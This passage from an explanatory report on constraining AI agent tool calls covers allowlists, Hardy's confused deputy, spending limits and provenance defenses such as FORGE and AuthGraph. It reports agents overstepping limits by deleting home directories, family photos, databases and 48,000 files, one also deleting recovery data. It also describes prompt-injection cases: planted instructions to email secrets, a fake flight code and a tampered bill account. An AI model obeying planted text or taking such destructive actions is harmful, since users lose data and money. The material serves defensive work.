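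The operator can also use the same recordings to find entries that no call has used and consider removing them. Some of these entries may still be needed for rare tasks, such as a yearly one, so someone who knows the work should decide. Unused entries don't make builds fail, so it's best to schedule this review.

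## Permitted values used for the wrong purpose

A value can be on an allowlist for a good reason and still be wrong in a particular call. This contradicts the fourth premise of the argument for allowlists, that every permitted value is acceptable in every call that could include it.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory.

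The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects several checks on the file name. The compiler couldn't refuse names in other directories, because people had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse names in SYSX, because the directory didn't have that name when the developers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have had to change the compiler for each new one. The code had been correct until the staff granted the extra permission.

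He argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license for SYSX, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. He calls such a program a confused deputy. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not pass a capability for it.

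The maintenance agent is in a similar position. The operator allowed it to write anywhere in `/srv/agent/project`, but the path in a given call may come from the user's request or from an outside contributor's bug report. The validator gets the same path in either case. A contributor who isn't allowed to edit `deploy/release.yaml` can mention it in a bug report and hope that the agent edits it for them.

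Capabilities would solve part of this. If the user selected one file and the program gave the agent's tools a handle to that file alone, the agent couldn't write to any other. But maintenance work needs many files. If the agent has handles to all of them, the model still chooses among them after reading a mixture of trusted and untrusted text.

### Three ways to do harm with permitted values

Suppose the operator adds two tools. `delete_file` takes a `path` inside the project, and `send_file` sends a project file to one of twenty approved addresses. The user asks the agent to fix a failing test.

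The agent could delete the whole project through a series of permitted calls. The validator would accept each call because every path is inside the allowed directory. Removing `delete_file` wouldn't help much, because `write_file` can overwrite a file with empty content.

The agent could also write something harmful to a permitted file, such as a source code change that skips the password check. To stop this with an allowlist, the operator would need a list of acceptable values for `content`. An operator can list valid account numbers in advance, but the right text for a bug fix doesn't exist until the agent writes it. Whether the text is acceptable also depends on where it goes. A setting that turns off passwords may be fine in a test environment but dangerous in production.

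Structured files are a partial exception. A validator can parse a settings file and check each field, for example by requiring a timeout between 1 and 60 seconds. This replaces one free-text parameter with several small ones that the operator can list. Checking fields this way doesn't work for source code or the body of an email.

Finally, the agent could send the wrong document to an approved recipient, such as a customer list to an auditor who should receive only test reports. The basic decision rule checks each parameter separately, so it permits every combination of allowed values. With 1,000 files and 20 recipients, that's 20,000 pairs, of which the operator probably had a few dozen in mind. Nobody will list the pairs by hand, but if every file and recipient has a sensitivity level, the validator can compare the two levels. Someone then has to label the files, and the validator should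 treat an unlabeled file as highly sensitive.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind with FORGE, their system for enforcing policies on agents. The rule lets an agent read files up to its own clearance and send email only to recipients with equal or higher clearance. A document contained planted instructions to email top-secret plans to an outsider. An agent with only a written warning against leaks sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule, the agent never sent them, and it still completed a harmless email task every time. But because the rule compares the recipient's clearance with the agent's rather than with the document's, it would also block a harmless document sent to anyone with lower clearance than the agent.

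### Limits that cover several calls

Whether an email is safe can depend on what the agent read before writing it. Palumbo and colleagues tested a second policy that lets the agent read any file but blocks an external email if both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it. A check limited to the recipient and the message can't enforce this policy. In another deployment, FORGE lets a coding agent publish its changes only after security scans have covered every recent edit. The publishing command is the same whether or not the scans have run.

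Checking only the final result can also miss these violations. In a simulated shop, the rules prohibited changing an order's address after changing its items. Palumbo and colleagues examined 1,368 trials without FORGE and found three in which the agent changed the items and then, in a later turn, the address. All three received full marks because the database ended up in the right state.

Payments need a limit across calls for a simpler reason. If each refund can be at most $50, the validator permits a $50 refund however many times the agent requests it:

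```text
1,000 calls × $50 = $50,000
```

An attacker could cause this, but so could an agent stuck in a loop. The operator therefore needs a cumulative limit, which caps the total over a period. With a limit of $500 a day, ten full refunds go through and the eleventh fails. A safe version works like this:

```text
Before each refund:
  1. Lock the running total.
  2. If total + amount > limit, release the lock and refuse.
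  3. Add the amount to the total and release the lock.
  4. Send the refund.
  5. Subtract the amount again only if the payment service
     confirms that the refund failed.
```

Without the lock, two parallel calls could each check a $50 refund against a total of $450, both pass, and bring the total to $550, over the $500 limit. The total also has to cover all conversations, or an attacker can start a new one whenever the limit is reached. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can refund $500 just before and $500 just after, so a rolling 24-hour window is safer.

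A cumulative limit caps the total loss, which the per-call ceiling does not, but it can't distinguish legitimate refunds from fraudulent ones. On a busy day it will refuse a legitimate customer, and an attacker can still take everything below the limit. The same approach can cap deletions at, say, 20 per task, but only if the count includes files that a shell command deletes. Palumbo and colleagues note that FORGE's policy language has no built-in notion of time, so anyone writing a rate limit has to track timestamps by hand.

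### Rules about where a value came from

Provenance is the record of where an argument's value came from, and a provenance rule checks both that record and the value. For the `refund` tool, a rule might permit a customer number that came from the order the user has open and refuse the same number if it came only from an email. Such a rule addresses Hardy's problem more directly than an allowlist can, because it separates values the user chose from values someone else supplied.

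Everything a language model reads can influence everything it writes afterward, so FORGE records each model output as depending on all the messages the model received. A rule based on this record alone treats every call as suspect once the model has read one untrusted web page. FORGE's provenance policy is more precise because it checks individual arguments.

FORGE intercepts each proposed action, gathers facts about the action and what came before it, and evaluates the operator's rules. These are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A rule that denies the action overrides one that allows it. The provenance policy makes these checks:

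1. If untrusted text could have influenced a call that sends something, every destination must appear in the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source. A call that leaves its destination field empty fails.
2. The user must have requested that kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation. Only the original request counts, so text in a file can't supply the consent.
3. The specific target must also be authorized. Usually this means that the user named it or that it is in the operator's records.
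4. If the user described the target instead, for example as the largest file, FORGE works out the answer from the tool's listing and compares it with the argument. Every relevant listing must give the same answer.
5. A web request influenced by untrusted text needs an address from a trusted source. Otherwise, the user must have asked for browsing and the address must not carry data from the conversation.

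After the agent deletes the largest file, a new listing shows a different largest file, so a model that repeated the step could delete one file after another. Requiring every listing to agree prevents this. Reads and new calendar events are exempt from the target check.

These rules would stop the maintenance agent from deleting the project while fixing a test, because the user never requested a deletion. They would do little about harmful source code, because `content` is neither a destination nor a target. They might also let the agent send the customer list to the auditor, if the user had asked it to send the auditor something. Preventing that would require another rule about which document to send.

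Palumbo and colleagues tested the policy on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. They ran each setup five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. The table shows the versions in which the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. The attack figures leave out attempts that FORGE blocked completely.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
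| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a list of tools chosen for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| With a rule on the whole context | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| With FORGE's argument rules | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Checking individual arguments instead of applying the rule to the whole context nearly doubled task completion, with about the same security. Even so, the agent finished only 36 of the 151 harmless runs in which FORGE refused something. The overall completion rate implies that it finished about 80% of the runs that had no refusal, although the tasks that led to refusals may have been harder anyway.

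In all ten attacks that still succeeded with the argument rules, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer. FORGE checks tool calls, so it had nothing to block. When the researchers didn't repeat the user's request, the agent also made three unwanted hotel bookings. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the dates matched the user's, so every argument passed. The user had asked for the highest-rated hotel under a certain price, but FORGE had no rule for those criteria.

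Provenance also helps when nobody is attacking. In a customer service test, one airline rule blocked bookings with checked bags unless the customer had asked for bags. Two bags is a valid value, but an agent that adds them unprompted costs the customer money. Agents tried to add unrequested bags 22 times. With the full set of airline rules, average task completion across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though it fell slightly for one of them.

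### Comparing a plan with what happened

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a defense that uses one graph to describe what the agent should do and another to record what it did. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. A hotel listing contains planted text with a fake flight code and an instruction to visit a web page.

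First, a planning model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It produces the authorization graph, which contains the expected sequence of tools and the permitted source of each important argument. Here, the flight code must come from the flight search. The planning model never receives the attacker's text, so that text can't affect the graph.

A second model builds a graph of the actual run, including the untrusted text. The attacker may mislead this model about why the agent did something, so the checker uses the graph mainly to extract the sequence of calls. It then compares that sequence with the plan:

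1. If the plan is finished and the agent calls a tool that was never authorized, the program blocks the call.
2. If an unexpected tool appears earlier, a model judges whether it is a reasonable extra step. Checking the calendar passes, but visiting the attacker's page doesn't.
3. For a permitted tool, the checker looks for each important value in the original text from its permitted source. The fake flight code appears in the hotel listing but not in the flight results, so the booking should fail.

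If the text search in the last step finds nothing, another model decides whether to accept the value. The instructions that Wang and colleagues publish for this model seem to undermine the example. The model must accept a value unless it can quote a planted instruction from the permitted source. But the planted instruction is in the hotel listing, and the model receives the flight results, so it would have nothing to quote and would have to accept the fake code. Unless the program handles this case in some other way, the design as published wouldn't stop that booking.

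Some tasks need steps that nobody can plan in advance, such as replying to whichever emails are urgent. For these, the planner marks a point where it may plan again after reading the new material, using only tools from a list it chose earlier. The attacker's text can influence this second plan but can't add tools to the list.

The arrows in this table point from the result without a defense to the result with AuthGraph:

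| Test and model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% | 54% → 58% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% | 43% → 44% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% | 55% → 47% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% | 38% → 31% |

These are good results, especially on AgentDyn, but they aren't directly comparable with FORGE's because the undefended GPT-4o agent started from a different attack success rate. AuthGraph nearly doubled the running time and used about four times as many tokens. Removing the check on argument sources raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 1% to 18%, so the check helps despite the odd instructions.

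### When only an untrusted document has the answer

The request to pay the bill in a particular file, which neither Progent nor NOMOS handled correctly, is also hard for provenance rules, because the correct account number appears only in the bill. Suppose an attacker adds a line to the file with "updated" payment details and a different account. Applying the published rules of both systems gives these results:

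| | The real account | The attacker's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE, supplier not in the operator's records | refuse | refuse |
| FORGE, supplier in the operator's records | permit | refuse |
| AuthGraph, with the bill as the permitted source | permit | permit |

FORGE gets both cases right only when someone has already recorded the supplier's account, and the result then depends mainly on that list of known accounts. AuthGraph accepts the account number in both cases because it appears in the file the user named. It would usefully block an account number planted in another document, but it can't distinguish a genuine line in the bill from a fraudulent one.

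Wang and colleagues explain that their defense distinguishes runs by which tools the agent used and what kind of source each argument had. An honest bill and an altered one can produce runs that match in both respects, so any test that uses only those features must give both the same result. They exclude such attacks from their scores. In around 40% of the tasks in their AgentDyn evaluation, the user told the agent to rely on outside material. Two of 60 samples turned into missed attacks, a rate of about 3%, which is higher than the 2% they report for attacks overall.

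Wang and colleagues argue that these cases aren't violations, because the user chose to trust the document. That seems too generous to the defense. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill trusts the file for the amount owed, and probably hasn't agreed to pay whoever last edited it. In Hardy's terms, the editor is using the user's authority to make a payment, just as the Tymshare user used the compiler's authority. Wang and colleagues are right that blocking every value from a document would break many ordinary tasks. Asking the user to approve a new supplier's account number helps only if they can verify it outside the document.

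### Files lost without an attacker

Most documented file losses involve no attacker. Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, while the model chose a wrong action in 130. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved files outside the project. A directory allowlist can help with those cases, but not with damage inside the project. People tend to publish dramatic failures, so these proportions may not match everyday use.

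A directory list would have prevented several of the accidents from 2025 and 2026, provided that the operating system enforced it on shell commands:

- In June 2025, a Cursor agent that was migrating some code deleted everything on the user's computer, according to a list of accidents by the security company Adversa AI.
- In November 2025, Claude Code tried to remove a directory that it had mistakenly named `~`. The shell interprets that character as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts. A check on the text alone could have mistaken the name for an ordinary directory in the project.
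- In December 2025, Claude Code included the home directory in a command meant to delete three project folders. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's own explanation of the error. Adversa AI lists what appears to be the same accident and reports that the user couldn't recover the data, because the drive had already cleared the deleted blocks.
- In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the home directory by mistake. In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he says this happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off the sandbox.
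- In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project, but a Windows junction in the copy led to the real files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the agent deleted about 48,000 of those files in 103 seconds. That was too fast for anyone to step in. An allowlist containing only the test copy would have prevented this if the check resolved junctions, but not if it compared only the path's text. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the agent also deleted data that might have helped to undo the damage.

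In other accidents, the lost files were probably in a place where the agent was supposed to work. In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov had Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, organize his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he had approved deleting only temporary Office files, but the agent deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photos. An allowlist that included the desktop wouldn't have protected a folder on it. In July 2026, a packaging script written by Cursor's agent emptied a user's notes folder, which was the script's default output location. The user's forum post, *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, describes it as a folder they worked in daily, so an allowlist would probably have included it.

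On November 4, 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. A directory allowlist would have had to include the documents that Baude wanted renumbered. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were recovered through Dropbox. Cross attributes the recovery to Dropbox keeping old versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

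Directory lists are even less relevant to databases and servers. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. According to Adversa AI, Claude Code wiped every table in a live database in July 2026, and the owner rebuilt it within hours. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly destroyed a finished television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The operator could have withheld the access or, if the agent needed it, kept a backup that the agent had no permission to delete.

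Git is a useful but incomplete backup for source code. It doesn't keep files the user has set it to ignore, and its history normally sits in a directory inside the project, where the agent can delete it. The packaging script deleted that directory along with the notes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes building undo into the file system. Its prototype, YoloFS, saves an agent's changes separately and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the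 same as without YoloFS, and asked the user fewer questions.

This would probably have saved the photos, the notes and the 48,000 project files, assuming the users reviewed the changes before accepting them. A user can easily spot a mass deletion but may miss one bad line in a source file. Undo also can't take back a secret that the agent has read and sent to someone. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before allowing access to sensitive locations, such as the home directory.
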